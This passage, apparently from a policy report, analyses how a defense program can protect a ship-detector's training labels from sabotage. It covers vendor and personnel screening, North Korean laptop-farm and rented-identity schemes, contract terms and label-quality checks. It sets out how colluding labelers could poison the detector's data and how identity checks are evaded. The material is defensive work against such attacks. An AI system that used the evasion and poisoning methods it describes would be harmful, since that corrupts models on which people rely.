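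A vendor's growth can matter as much as its ownership. An assessment of Enabled Intelligence done the month before it started hiring for Sequoia would have missed most of its later labelers, because they didn't work there yet.

### A decision for the ship-image program

Suppose US investors own the vendor, and its subcontractor is owned by a company in the country where the 60 overseas labelers work. The review produces these findings.

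| Finding | Rating | Condition for approval |
|---|---|---|
| The platform administrator can change labels after review, and the platform doesn't keep the old ones | High | The platform keeps every version and automatically sends the office a copy of each batch when reviewers finish |
| The prime contractor's data engineer builds the training file alone | High | A second person compares the training file with the office's copy |
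| Five specialists at the vendor label the likely warships, and one of them gets all the unusual vessels | High | Two randomly chosen specialists label each of these images separately, and the office's analysts settle disagreements |
| The vendor has never assessed its subcontractor and has no list of its labelers | High | The subcontractor receives no images until the vendor has assessed it and passed the tracing test on its work |
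| The office's own analysts label the test images | Low | None |

The office should approve the vendor only if it meets all four conditions before the full job begins. Most of them add little work. If the specialists handle 2,500 images each, labeling these a second time takes about 208 hours and makes sabotage much harder. Five specialists can form ten pairs, and only three of those pairs would consist entirely of saboteurs if three specialists were saboteurs. They could agree on a wrong label for about 30% of the frigates, too few to make the detector miss a clear one. Mislabeling more than half would take four saboteurs. For the rare landing ship, the number of saboteurs needed rises from one to four.

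The analysts, not the vendor's lead labeler, have to settle the disagreements. Otherwise, a dishonest lead labeler working with two dishonest specialists could decide the label in seven of the ten pairs.

A single administrator can do more harm than the overseas subcontractor, because the administrator could change every frigate label in the collection. If the platform assigned frigates at random, the subcontractor would label about 30% of them. If its managers ordered all 60 labelers to mark every frigate as a cargo ship, the detector's estimate for a clear frigate would settle near 0.7, still above the alarm threshold of 0.5, though the detector would miss some blurred frigates.

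The subcontractor's rating is high mainly because the vendor knows so little about it, and an SR-6 review covers a supplier's ability to assess the companies below it. If the vendor can't meet that condition in time, the office should have the 140 US employees label all the images. Each would then handle about 3,570 images instead of 2,500, which adds around 18 hours of work per person. With so little extra work required, the office has no good reason to accept an unknown workforce to keep the schedule.

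If the vendor meets the conditions, its overall rating falls to moderate. Four specialists could still work together, and the office's analysts might not notice in time. The office should list this remaining risk in the evidence for the authorization to operate, along with the companies it reviewed and the date of each test.

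## Screening the people who label

A vendor can pass an SR-6 review and provide a complete staff list even when other people are doing some of the listed workers' jobs. Assessing the company also shows little about whether a particular labeler has a criminal record, heavy debts or ties to a foreign intelligence service. Three controls in SP 800-53 matter most for screening individuals, but their wording suits people who run or build computer systems better than people who label images.

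### The controls and their baselines

PS-3, personnel screening, requires an organization to screen people before giving them access to a system and to rescreen them under conditions it sets. NIST gives background investigations and agency checks as examples but lets the organization decide how thorough the screening should be. One optional addition to PS-3 requires people to hold a clearance for the most highly classified information they can reach on the system. Others let the organization set extra criteria for controlled unclassified information (CUI) or require a certain citizenship.

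PS-7, the control on external personnel security, applies to outside companies. Its current text, in FedRAMP's *Personnel Security*, requires the organization to set and document security requirements for those companies' staff, make the companies comply, and monitor whether they do. The companies must also report when certain staff leave or transfer.

SA-21, developer screening, covers the outside developers of any system, component or service the organization names. They must have suitable access authorizations and meet any further criteria, which can include background checks and nationality. According to CSF Tools' *SA-21*, developers also give the organization a list of everyone authorized to do development work so it can verify the screening.

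PS-3 and PS-7 are in the low, moderate and high baselines, so they still apply if an official rates the ship detector low and SR-6 no longer does. SA-21 is only in the high baseline, so a moderate-impact program has to add it separately. DoD also grades cloud services by the sensitivity of their data, and myctrl.tools' *SA-21 Developer Screening* lists the control for levels 5 and 6 and the high version of level 4.

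### Whether the controls fit a labeler

Suppose a labeler who has only an account on the vendor's platform quits in the middle of the ship-image job. PS-7 requires the vendor to report a departure only if the labeler had a badge or credentials from the organization, or privileges on the system. If the program office drew the system's boundary around the finished detector, the vendor has no duty under PS-7 to report this one. Including the platform in the system would create that duty, but the rest of the baseline would then apply to the platform too, which could be expensive. PS-3 has the same limitation because it requires screening before access to "the system."

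The other parts of PS-7 don't depend on government accounts. The office can use them to require screening for every labeler and a report of every departure, but it must put both requirements in the contract and set a deadline for the reports. Cloudaware's *PS-7 External Personnel Security* gives 24 hours for FedRAMP systems, but FedRAMP's current page sets no period. One day seems right for the ship-image program, because labelers finish in about a week and someone else could keep working through a departed labeler's open account.

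Whether a labeler is a developer under SA-21 is less clear. The control doesn't mention labeling and ties access authorizations to "official government duties", which a labeler at a private company may not have. But labels help determine what a detector does, and NIST's planned AI overlays include training data among the components to protect. The office can largely settle the question by naming the labeled dataset as a component when it fills in the blank in SA-21. The vendor is then the developer of that component, and its list of authorized individuals should include every labeler, reviewer and administrator.

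### Levels of screening

The times in the table are rough estimates, not legal deadlines, and backlogs can lengthen them.

| Level | What it checks | Usual time | Data that calls for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | Whether a document is genuine and belongs to the person presenting it | Minutes to a few days | Any data, including public images |
| Background check | Criminal records, earlier jobs and education, usually through a private firm | Days to a few weeks | Unclassified images and instructions that are not public |
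| US-person status | Citizenship, permanent residence, or refugee or asylum status | Minutes to a few days, if the person has the documents | Technical data under export rules |
| Public-trust investigation | Criminal, financial and employment history, examined by the government | Weeks to months | Sensitive unclassified data, when misuse could do serious damage |
| Security clearance | Similar subjects in more depth, plus foreign contacts and conduct, with continued monitoring | Months, sometimes over a year | Classified data |

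US-person status matters for legal reasons and isn't evidence that a labeler is trustworthy. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which control exports of military equipment and know-how, treat showing technical data to a foreign person as an export, even inside the United States. Technical data means information needed to design, build, operate or repair a controlled item. An ordinary commercial satellite photograph of a ship usually isn't technical data, but a labeling guide that explains how the ship appears on a military radar could be. The office should therefore have an export specialist review both the labeling instructions and the images.

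ITAR's definition of a "US person" includes permanent residents who aren't citizens, but usually excludes people on work visas, even if they work in the United States. ITAR doesn't require vendors to hire only citizens, and a vendor that does so may break US employment law unless another law or the government contract requires citizenship.

An agency has to sponsor a public-trust investigation or a clearance, so a company can't simply buy one. The agency may refuse to sponsor someone who never uses its systems. Investigations also take far longer than many labeling jobs. In the ship-image program, a clearance that takes six months would hold up about one week of work. Vendors with military customers therefore have good reason to recruit people who already have clearances.

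None of these levels tests whether someone can label a ship correctly. They are also based mainly on a person's past, so somebody with a clean record and a new motive would probably pass.

### Screening levels for the ship-image program

If screening depended only on the data, which anyone can buy, nobody would need more than an identity and background check. The platform administrator, who can change every label, would get the same screening as a labeler who handles 0.5% of the images.

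A better principle, from NIST's discussion of SA-21, is that developers may need to be as trustworthy as the people who will use the finished system. Under control PS-2, organizations also rate the risk of each position. The office can therefore set a minimum level of screening based on the data and raise it for roles that could do more harm.

| Role | People | Screening | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
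| Office's own analysts | Varies | Security clearance, which they already have | They label the test images and settle disagreements |
| Platform administrator, data engineer and lead labeler | 3 | Public-trust investigation or an existing clearance | Each can affect labels across the collection |
| Vendor's reviewers | 7 | The same | Each can overrule labelers on 5,000 images |
| Warship specialists | 5 | The same | They label the frigates and the rare landing ship |
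| Vendor's other labelers | 135 | Verified identity and background check | Each handles 0.5% of the images, with few warships |
| Subcontractor's labelers | 60 | Verified identity, a local background check and work on site | They handle the same share, but US investigators can't easily check their history |

The subcontractor's three reviewers aren't in the table because the office would struggle to screen them to the level their role requires. The vendor's seven reviewers can take over their 15,000 images, which adds about 36 hours of work for each vendor reviewer.

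Only 15 of the 210 contractor staff need the more demanding screening. If no agency will sponsor investigations for them, the vendor can fill those 15 jobs with people who already hold clearances. If the labeling guide contains technical data, the overseas subcontractor can't receive it without US government authorization, and the vendor must also confirm that its own staff are US persons.

### When someone else is behind the account

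Screening a remote worker helps only if the person who passed also does the labeling. Official cases from IT work show several ways to get around screening. These cases are analogies, because the workers were programmers and other IT staff rather than labelers, and their main aim was to earn money for North Korea.

In April 2026, the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* described how North Korean workers used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at over 100 US companies. Helpers in the United States kept the companies' laptops in their homes, an arrangement known as a laptop farm, and attached devices that let the workers control the laptops from abroad while appearing to be at US addresses.

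One of the victims was a California defense contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Between January 19 and April 2, 2024, someone overseas used one of its laptops to access files that included data marked as ITAR-controlled. That ten-week period is far longer than the entire ship-image job would take.

A background check on a stolen identity examines the victim's record, which may be clean. A rented identity can be even harder to detect. Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, a Maryland man, obtained remote programming jobs and let others use his login to do the work, according to the Justice Department's *Maryland Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud*. One of them was in China and was probably North Korean. The Record's *Maryland man sentenced for N. Korea IT worker scheme* reports that 13 companies paid Vong more than $970,000 and that some of the work was for the Federal Aviation Administration.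 Vong used his real identity, so confirming it wouldn't have exposed the scheme. Checking his education and experience might have, because he had lied about both.

Stricter checks have led to more elaborate deception. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) warns that North Korean workers pay Americans to appear on camera, complete identity checks and submit fingerprints for them. VOA's *DOJ charges 14 in North Korean IT worker scheme* describes an Ohio indictment alleging that conspirators arranged for an actor to attend a job interview in person. Some North Korean workers pass the job on to freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or nearby countries. An employer may therefore have one person's name on file while a second person controls the account and a third does the work.

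Labeling is probably less attractive to people who want money, because it usually pays much less than programming. But a foreign government that wanted to corrupt labels could use the same methods and wouldn't care about the wages. Crowdsourcing platforms are also exposed to these methods. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), issued jointly with other governments, says that workers open accounts on online platforms with images of other people's identity documents. The signs in the table come mainly from that alert, and the last column lists ways to evade them.

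| Problem | Signs the platform can look for | Why the signs can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rented account | The payment account is in another name, or several accounts use one identity document | The real owner collects the pay and returns for identity checks |
| False location | Remote-control software on the computer, or a network address from a service that hides locations | The laptop really is in a US home |
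| Shared login | One account used from several addresses within a short time, or an implausible number of hours | A team takes turns through one computer |

Honest labelers can show some of these signs too. Relatives who work from the same home or refugees who use the same internet connection may share a network address. The FBI says that no single sign is reliable and that aggressive screening can shut out legitimate workers, so it recommends combining several signs and checking identity throughout employment.

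Requiring people to work at a supervised site makes all three problems much harder to hide. A stand-in can attend one interview, but to keep up the deception they would have to come to the office every day and label ships themselves. The vendor still has to prevent colleagues from using each other's logins.

### Microsoft's engineers in China

Another case from IT work shows the risk of having trusted people supervise work they don't understand. In July 2025, the American investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain DoD cloud systems. DoD required people who handled its sensitive cloud data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft therefore had "digital escorts" in the United States with security clearances enter the engineers' commands.

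Many escorts lacked the skills to judge those commands. One job advertisement required a Secret clearance but listed technical skills only as "highly preferred", with pay starting at $18 an hour. A former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system told ProPublica that escorts would not recognize a harmful program with an innocent name. Microsoft said its engineers abroad had no direct access to customer data, and a former executive pointed to audit logs and other safeguards. ProPublica didn't establish that any of the engineers had attacked a US system.

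Microsoft said it had told the government about the escorts. But a security plan it submitted to DoD did not mention foreign engineers or operations in China, according to a copy ProPublica obtained. A program office should ask a labeling vendor directly where its people work and who supervises them, because a security plan can omit both.

Microsoft announced in July that it would stop using engineers in China for DoD cloud services. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth initially wrote that engineers from any foreign country should "NEVER" maintain or access DoD systems. The rule that followed was narrower. Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025) dates it to September. According to ProPublica, it has three main parts:

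- Only people from "non-adversarial countries" may work on DoD cloud systems.
- Escorts must be technically qualified in the system they give others access to.
- Logs must identify the escort and the person escorted, with their countries of origin, and record the commands they run and the settings they change.

The rule covers cloud services sold to DoD. It may not keep labelers in China away from images on a vendor's own platform, so an office that wants to exclude those labelers should do so in the contract.

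The requirement for qualified escorts may be the part of DoD's response most useful for labeling. A reviewer with a clearance who can't tell a frigate from a cargo ship is much like an escort who can't read code. The seven reviewers in the ship-image program should therefore pass a ship-recognition test as well as a public-trust investigation.

### Pay and working conditions

Low pay could contribute to sabotage by creating resentment or making a bribe more tempting. Workers' accounts from Figure Eight, Appen and Amazon Mechanical Turk describe undisclosed customers and, in some cases, low pay or distrust, but no sabotage. Kauffman stopped doing a task because she suspected that her labels would help catch people crossing a border. Others might not do the same, but this is a reason not to treat a badly paid or dissatisfied labeler as a suspect.

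Pay by the task encourages careless work because it rewards rushing. Carelessness tends to produce errors in many classes, often when someone works very fast. It should also cause errors on gold items, which are tasks with known answers hidden among the others. A labeler who is accurate on everything except one class of frigate fits sabotage better, but may also have misunderstood an instruction. To show intent, an investigator would need further evidence, such as a payment, a message or an attempt to hide changes.

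Better pay probably offers little protection against a determined government. At $22 an hour, the four warship specialists needed to hide the frigate would together earn about $183,000 a year, which a foreign intelligence service could easily afford. Finding four people who would agree, without any of them reporting the offer, would be harder than paying them. Fair treatment may help, because people who trust their employer are perhaps more willing to report an approach.

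Pay may have a stronger effect on who is behind the account. The FBI says North Korean teams look for Americans under financial stress, who may rent out their identities without asking questions. A labeler who earns a dollar or two an hour could make more by renting out a verified account than by using it. A vendor can reduce that temptation by paying a reasonable hourly wage, particularly to reviewers, and by setting quotas that leave time to examine each image. These measures should also reduce honest mistakes, so they are worthwhile even if nobody attempts sabotage.

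### The case for offshore labor

The 60 overseas labelers in the ship-image program handle 150,000 images, which takes 2,500 hours at one minute each. US staff would cost $50,000 to $60,000 at an apprentice's wage of $20 to $24 an hour, while the overseas labelers would cost $12,500 at an assumed $5 an hour. The difference is small for a military program, and the cost of screening and supervision abroad would shrink it further. For 100 million images, though, the difference would be roughly $25 million to $32 million.

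Microsoft made a similar argument about its engineers. A former manager told ProPublica that hiring Americans to maintain the federal cloud would have made it too expensive for the government. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but replacing a large skilled workforce does cost money.

Language skills and local knowledge are stronger reasons to work with people abroad. Appen recruited Somali speakers in Kenya for its language projects, and a program that needed several dialects might find few qualified people with US clearances. Someone who grew up near a foreign harbor may recognize a local type of fishing boat that an apprentice in Virginia would mistake for a patrol vessel.

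Offshore labelers make the most sense for public images and recordings, when their knowledge matters and the instructions contain no technical data. The vendor can verify their identities, have them work at a supervised site and keep them away from rare warship classes. It also needs at least one screened person who knows the language or region well enough to check the work. Without that person, the office would have to rely on experts it hasn't screened or use novices whose clearances wouldn't make their labels more accurate.

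## Writing the labeling contract

A labeling vendor doesn't have to screen its labelers, keep them at an approved site or report a departure unless its contract requires it. DoD contracts already include several security clauses, but these deal mostly with leaks and break-ins, so the program office has to write its own terms to protect the labels from sabotage.

### What the standard clauses require

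The clauses belong to the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), which adds DoD's own rules to the general federal purchasing rules. DoD is reorganizing the DFARS. Most of the cybersecurity rules were in Subparts 204.73 and 204.75, according to JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*. They are now in Part 240, but the clauses have kept their numbers. The table follows the July 2026 version, in the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026).

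| Clause | Main duty | When it matters | Flow-down to subcontractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 252.204-7012 | Protect covered defense information and report cyber incidents within 72 hours | An unclassified contractor system holds such information | Yes, if they handle the information or provide support that DoD has designated as operationally critical |
| 252.204-7021 | Hold the required cybersecurity certification status | The office sets a level, and a system handles CUI or nonpublic contract information | Yes, if they handle either kind of information |
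| 252.239-7018 | Reduce supply-chain risk | The contract is for information technology that forms part of, or supports, a national security system | None written into the clause |

Covered defense information is, roughly, CUI that DoD supplies for a contract or that the contractor collects or creates for it. Satellite images that anyone can buy don't qualify, but a guide to recognizing warships on radar might. The finished labels might too, because DoD counts datasets among its examples of technical information. The office should decide what qualifies before it awards the contract and mark the material accordingly. Otherwise the vendor may reasonably conclude that it has nothing to protect under the first clause.

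All three clauses apply to commercial products and services. The first two exempt purchases that consist solely of commercial off-the-shelf items, which are goods that companies sell to the public in quantity and supply to the government unchanged. The exemption does not cover labeling the office's own images to order. It could cover a finished dataset with many buyers, so the office may lose the protection of those two clauses when it knows least about the labelers.

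The third clause has no flow-down requirement. In the ship-image program, the prime contractor would have to reduce supply-chain risk, but its labeling vendor wouldn't automatically have the same duty. The office can close this gap by requiring the prime contractor to pass the clause on to the vendor. It should also check which type of agreement it is using, because DFARS clauses don't automatically apply to "other transactions", flexible agreements that DoD often uses for prototypes.

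### What a certified vendor has shown

Clause 252.204-7012 requires contractors to follow SP 800-171, and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) checks whether they do. Level 1 covers basic protection of nonpublic contract information. Level 2 covers CUI, and Level 3 adds protection against more capable attackers.

NIST wrote SP 800-171 to protect the confidentiality of CUI. Some of its requirements also help protect labels, since a company must limit access to its systems and be able to trace actions to individual users. But CMMC assessors don't check labels against the images, so certification shows that a vendor protects sensitive files, not that its labels are correct.

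DoD now asks for less evidence even on confidentiality. On July 13, 2026, it suspended the second phase of CMMC, which would have introduced outside assessments from November 10. *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), the Department of War's announcement, left the first phase's self-assessments in place. In a September 3 memo, DoD then directed contracting officers to remove requirements for outside assessments from solicitations and existing contracts, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*. An office can still ask for a self-assessment at Level 1 or 2.

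Prime contractors may continue to demand more. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that in a summer 2026 survey by Redspin, which assesses contractors for CMMC, only 23.3% of prime contractors were relaxing the second-phase requirements for their subcontractors, and 39.5% hadn't decided. Redspin has an interest in the answer, but a labeling vendor should still ask its prime contractor before canceling an assessment.

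When DoD announced the suspension, it cited estimated costs of $593,800 for a small business that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. Labeling all 500,000 images in the ship-image program takes about 8,330 hours, or $183,000 in wages at $22 an hour. Even the cheaper assessment would cost more than twice that, so it makes sense only if the vendor can spread the expense over many contracts.

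The ship-image program may need no more than Level 1. The images are public, but the labels are made for the government and not meant for release, so they count as nonpublic contract information even if they aren't CUI. Spending the money saved on checking the labels would do more to make them reliable than requiring a higher level would. DoD's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, made a similar point about cybersecurity in September, when she said compliance "doesn't equal security" and described it as a check at one point in time.

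### Is a deliberately wrong label a cyber incident?

The 72-hour reporting duty would be valuable if it covered sabotaged labels, but whether it does depends on who changed the label, how they changed it, and what information the system holds.

| Event | Reportable under 252.204-7012? |
|---|---|
| An outsider steals a password and changes labels that are covered defense information | Yes |
| The platform administrator changes such labels after review without permission | Almost certainly |
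| A labeler deliberately enters wrong labels through their own account | Unclear |
| Any of these happens on a system without covered defense information | Usually not |

Read literally, the definition of a cyber incident would require the vendor to report every mislabeled ship within 72 hours, which DoD is very unlikely to have intended. The definition covers "actions taken through the use of computer networks" that cause a compromise or could harm a system or the information in it. A labeler on an online platform uses a network, and a wrong label harms the information whether it is deliberate or an honest mistake.

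The vendor could instead rely on the definition of a compromise, which includes unauthorized changes that violate a system's security policy. It could argue that the labeler was authorized to set labels. The office can weaken this argument by making the vendor's security policy forbid deliberately false labels. That wouldn't help with a system that holds no covered defense information, or with a classified system, which the clause doesn't cover. A labeling contract therefore needs its own clause requiring the vendor to report suspected manipulation.

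### The power to exclude a supplier

Clause 252.239-7018 comes closer to the problem because it defines supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system, including its design and integrity. A foreign agent who mislabels training images fits that definition, though a labeler who acts out of resentment may not count as an adversary. The clause states the vendor's duty in one sentence and names no measures, so a vendor could claim to meet it with almost any security program.

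It is also uncertain whether labels count as information technology. The definition covers equipment, but also software and support services. If the detector will serve an intelligence or combat mission, the office can state in the contract that the labeling supports a national security system. This would make it harder for the vendor to argue later that the clause never applied.

The clause warns contractors that DoD may use 10 U.S.C. 3252, which lets it exclude suppliers. An authorized official can reject a bidder that fails a supply-chain standard, refuse consent for a subcontractor, or order a contractor to exclude a particular company. The official can also withhold the reasons, in which case the company can't challenge the decision in a bid protest.

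These powers belong to the Secretary of Defense and the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force, who can delegate them only to very senior acquisition officials. Before using them, the secretary or delegate needs a joint recommendation from DoD's acquisition chief and chief information officer, based on an intelligence risk assessment. The secretary or delegate must also determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. This process is far too slow to stop a suspicious subcontractor on a labeling job that takes about a week.

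An office that wants to keep this option open has to prepare in advance, because the procedure applies only if the solicitation includes a performance specification or evaluation factor about supply-chain risk, or if the contract or order includes a requirement about it. A solicitation that scores each bid on label tracing could meet this condition.

DoD designated the American AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026, so exclusion powers aren't limited to foreign suppliers. Lawyers should check the designation's current legal status before the office treats it as a precedent.

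### Who does the work, and where

A labeling contract mostly needs ordinary supply-chain terms. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), a signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, published guidance on AI supply chains with NSA and agencies from six other countries in October 2025 and updated it in March 2026. The agencies advise organizations to identify subcontractors, include security requirements and audit rights in contracts, and require suppliers to report incidents when they discover them.

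The guidance treats inaccurate labeling as an accidental quality problem and data poisoning as a separate, malicious one. Telling a sabotaged label from a mistaken one requires proof of intent, which the office may never get. Where possible, the contract should therefore depend on facts the office can establish, such as where someone worked or whether a label was wrong.

The sample terms below are starting points for a contracting officer and a lawyer, not approved DoD language. The first covers places of performance. Control SA-9(5) in SP 800-53 lets an organization restrict where a provider processes information, keeps data or performs services. The restriction has to cover people as well as servers:

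> Personnel may view, label, review or change program data only at the sites in Attachment A. Remote access from another location counts as work at that location.

The second sentence is aimed at laptop farms. It prevents the vendor from using the computer's approved address as an excuse, but it doesn't detect the farms.

Next comes consent to subcontractors. With this term the contracting officer can refuse a company without a decision by one of the secretaries:

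> The Contractor shall not give program data or labeling work to any other company, freelancer or online platform without the Contracting Officer's written consent. The same applies to any model or software that proposes, checks or changes labels.

A slow approval process could cost more than the labeling if a subcontractor dropped out midweek. The office can avoid this by approving a backup subcontractor in advance. To track software, it can ask for what the Australian guidance calls an AI bill of materials, a list of the components in an AI system, which should include the model that proposes labels. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a ban on DoD's use of AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and from certain countries, including China and Russia. The contract should also bar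 the vendor from using such a model for the program's labels, to avoid disputes over how far the ban extends.

Both terms bind only the company that signs them. In the ship-image program, the government has a contract with the prime contractor but none with the labeling vendor or its subcontractor. One more sentence deals with this:

> The Contractor shall include these terms in every subcontract for labeling, review or platform services and shall ensure that the Government has the same access to each subcontractor's sites and records.

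If the office orders labels under a larger software agreement, like DoD's agreement with Scale AI, it should attach the terms to the order. Otherwise, the agreement's general terms may be the only ones that apply.

### Records and inspections

To trace labels, the office needs the history of each one and a separate promise to keep the original:

> For every label, the Contractor shall deliver any value a model proposed, the labeler's first answer, and every later value, with the worker number, account, and time for each.

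> The Contractor shall not delete or overwrite an original label. It shall deliver a copy with each batch and keep its own copy for three years after final payment.

Worker numbers keep names out of the training file, but the vendor must keep the list that matches each number to a person. Having two copies lets the office notice if someone later alters one. The three-year period is a judgment, and a program that expects to use the detector for longer should ask for a longer period. By comparison, clause 252.204-7012 requires a contractor to preserve images of affected systems for at least 90 days after it reports an incident, but a detector might first miss a frigate long after that.

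The Australian guidance recommends tracking changes to data and who has held it, though it describes the more robust methods as still in development. Even a complete history shows only who entered a label and when, so someone still has to check the label against the image.

DoD already has a right to inspect contractors under clause 252.240-7997, which gives government assessors access to facilities, systems and staff. It applies only to assessments of SP 800-171, so the contract needs a broader right:

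> The Government may inspect labeling sites, platform accounts, assignment logs and error rates on one business day's notice, interview personnel, and relabel any sample. It may inspect platform records at any time without notice.

The notice period has to be short because each labeler finishes in about 42 hours of work. With ten days' notice, which a vendor might prefer, the office would arrive after the labelers had finished. Vendors can fairly ask for a limit on routine visits, such as two a year, but it shouldn't apply once either side suspects manipulation.

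Gold items, the hidden test tasks, also need a contract term. Many vendors use their own, but an administrator who knows which images they are can leave those labels correct and change others. The government should therefore choose the images, keep the answers and mix them in before the vendor receives anything:

> The Government may include images whose correct labels it has not disclosed. The Contractor shall treat them like all others and shall not try to identify them.

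The office has to protect the answers as carefully as its test labels, because comparing the vendor's labels with them is worthless if someone has corrupted the answers too. The Australian guidance gives the same warning about test data. The vendor needs a way to dispute an answer, because the office's analysts can also misidentify ships. An outside expert can review a disputed image, but the office then has to replace it, since the vendor now knows that the image is used to check its work.

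### Reporting and relabeling

SR-8, the SP 800-53 control on notification agreements, calls for agreements with suppliers about when they must report supply-chain compromises and other events. For labels, suspicion should be enough to trigger the duty:

> The Contractor shall notify the Contracting Officer within 24 hours after a supervisor has reason to suspect that anyone deliberately mislabeled data, including by changing or omitting a label. This applies whether or not the data is CUI or a computer system was compromised. The Contractor shall preserve all related records.

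An attachment can list examples of reportable incidents, such as a shared login, an offer of payment to a labeler, or changes to finished labels that nobody requested. DoD's 72-hour reporting deadline would take up much of a one-week job, and the prime contractor might train on the bad labels before it learns of the problem. Filing a report takes little time. A Federal Register notice estimates an average of about 25 minutes for each response under DoD's rules on safeguarding information and reporting cyber incidents.

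The greater harm to the vendor is to its reputation. DoD's rules for cyber incidents address this by not treating a report alone as evidence that the contractor's security was inadequate. The labeling contract should give the same assurance for reports of suspicious patterns, or supervisors will have a reason to call every such pattern a training problem.

The last term is relabeling at the vendor's expense. It should set a limit for each class, because a good average can hide errors in a single one:

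> If more than 10 of 100 checked images of any class are mislabeled, the Government may check another 100. If more than 10 of those are also mislabeled, the Contractor shall have different people relabel the affected images within ten days at no charge.

The second check protects honest vendors from failing by bad luck. If a vendor's ordinary error rate is 5%, the chance of more than 10 mistakes in a random 100 images is about 1.1%. With 20 classes, the chance that at least one will fail this way is 21%. The chance that a given class from that vendor will fail both checks is about 1 in 7,600. For a class with fewer than 100 images, like the rare landing ship, the office should check every image.

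This term can discourage reporting, because a vendor that reveals sabotage may have to pay for relabeling the data. The contract could split the cost if the vendor reports the problem before the government finds it. The government would then sometimes pay for part of the vendor's failure, but this is probably worth the money because an early report can arrive before training starts. Relabeling also doesn't cover the cost of training a new detector, and few labeling companies could afford to be liable for a missed warship.

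### What the terms would cost

The estimates below are for the ship-image program and assume vendor wages of $22 an hour and analyst wages at NGA's rates. They leave out overhead and profit.

| Term | Likely cost |
|---|---|
| Approved sites | None if the vendor keeps its present sites, or $37,500–$47,500 if US staff replace the overseas labelers |
| Consent to subcontractors | A few hours of review for each request, and possible delay |
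| Label histories and original labels | About 0.4 gigabytes per copy (four entries of 200 bytes for each image), plus software work if the platform doesn't save them |
| Inspection | $900–$1,500 for two officials for two days, plus the vendor's time |
| 5,000 gold items | $2,300–$4,000 for the analysts' labels and $1,800 for the vendor's |
| Notice of suspected manipulation | Under an hour for the report, plus the time to preserve records |
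| Relabeling | From about $920 for one labeler's images to $183,000 for the whole collection |

Relabeling is the only item that could ruin a small vendor, so bidders will probably raise their prices to cover it or ask for a cap on what they would have to pay. The office can agree to a cap for honest errors but not for labels that the vendor's staff changed deliberately. The terms on records are the best value because they cost little and every later investigation depends on them.

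### New rules from Congress

Two sections of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, could eventually make some of these terms standard. Section 1512 (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025, in AGORA, an archive of AI laws) gave DoD 180 days to adopt a cybersecurity policy for its AI systems. The policy must cover supply-chain attacks and include standards for testing and auditing systems to protect them from corruption. DoD also had to report to Congress on its current practices by August 31, 2026.

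Section 1513 is more relevant to contracts. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), DoD must develop a security framework for the AI it buys and then change DFARS, or take similar action, to make contractors follow it. The framework must cover supply-chain risks such as data poisoning. The Congressional Research Service's summary lists data poisoning under section 1512, but the term appears only in section 1513.

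This framework does not fit labelers neatly. Its item on workforce risks, including insider threats, refers to DoD's own workforce, so a vendor's labelers would fall under the supply-chain item. Training data counts as part of a covered AI system, but the rules apply only to contractors with a DoD agreement to develop, deploy, store or host such systems. Enabled Intelligence might be covered because its Sequoia contract is directly with NGA. The vendor in the ship-image program works for the prime contractor, so it would need a flow-down clause.

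Congress also told DoD to prioritize the most capable AI systems and to weigh security against delays in development, so an ordinary ship detector may get light requirements or none. Where feasible, the framework must extend existing programs such as CMMC, which DoD has partly suspended. CMMC examines computer systems rather than the accuracy of data, so an AI version could also miss inaccurate labels unless DoD adds a test of the labels.

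*CMMC for AI?* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that the law sets no deadline for the framework, only one for a progress report, due on June 16, 2026. It also notes that CMMC began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 act and took years to complete. DoD's July 2026 revision of DFARS Part 240 doesn't list section 1513 among the orders and decisions it carries out. DoD may not have met the deadlines in the law, so the office should ask its contracting officer for the section 1512 policy and any draft framework. It should also check whether the fiscal 2027 act amends either section.

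A long contract should allow for rules that don't exist yet. With all its options, Sequoia could run for seven years, and new requirements usually reach an existing contract only when someone modifies it. When DoD suspended part of CMMC, for example, it told contracting officers to change existing contracts before the next option or at the next routine modification. A labeling contract can set its own schedule:

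> If DoD issues AI security requirements that cover data labeling, the Contractor shall apply them to new batches within 60 days. The parties shall adjust the price for any added cost.

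## Checking label quality at scale

The contract can give the program office the right to plant gold items and relabel any sample, but the office still has to decide how many images to check and which ones. Labeling all 500,000 a second time would double the labeling cost. The cheaper checks that labeling companies use are good at catching labelers who are careless, confused or in a hurry, but a saboteur who mislabels only one class of frigate can pass most of these checks.

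### What the ordinary checks measure

| Check | What it measures | What it catches well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample review | The share of labels in a sample that a second person considers wrong | A labeler who is often wrong | Errors on a rare type of ship |
| Gold items | A labeler's accuracy on tasks with known answers | Guessing and rushing | Errors on types missing from the gold items |
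| Majority vote | The answer most labelers gave for an image | Isolated mistakes | A mistake that most of them share |
| Inter-annotator agreement | How often labelers give the same answer | Unclear instructions, random answers | Labelers who are wrong together |
| Dawid-Skene method | Each labeler's estimated error rates, class by class | A labeler who keeps confusing two classes | Collusion, and classes with few images |

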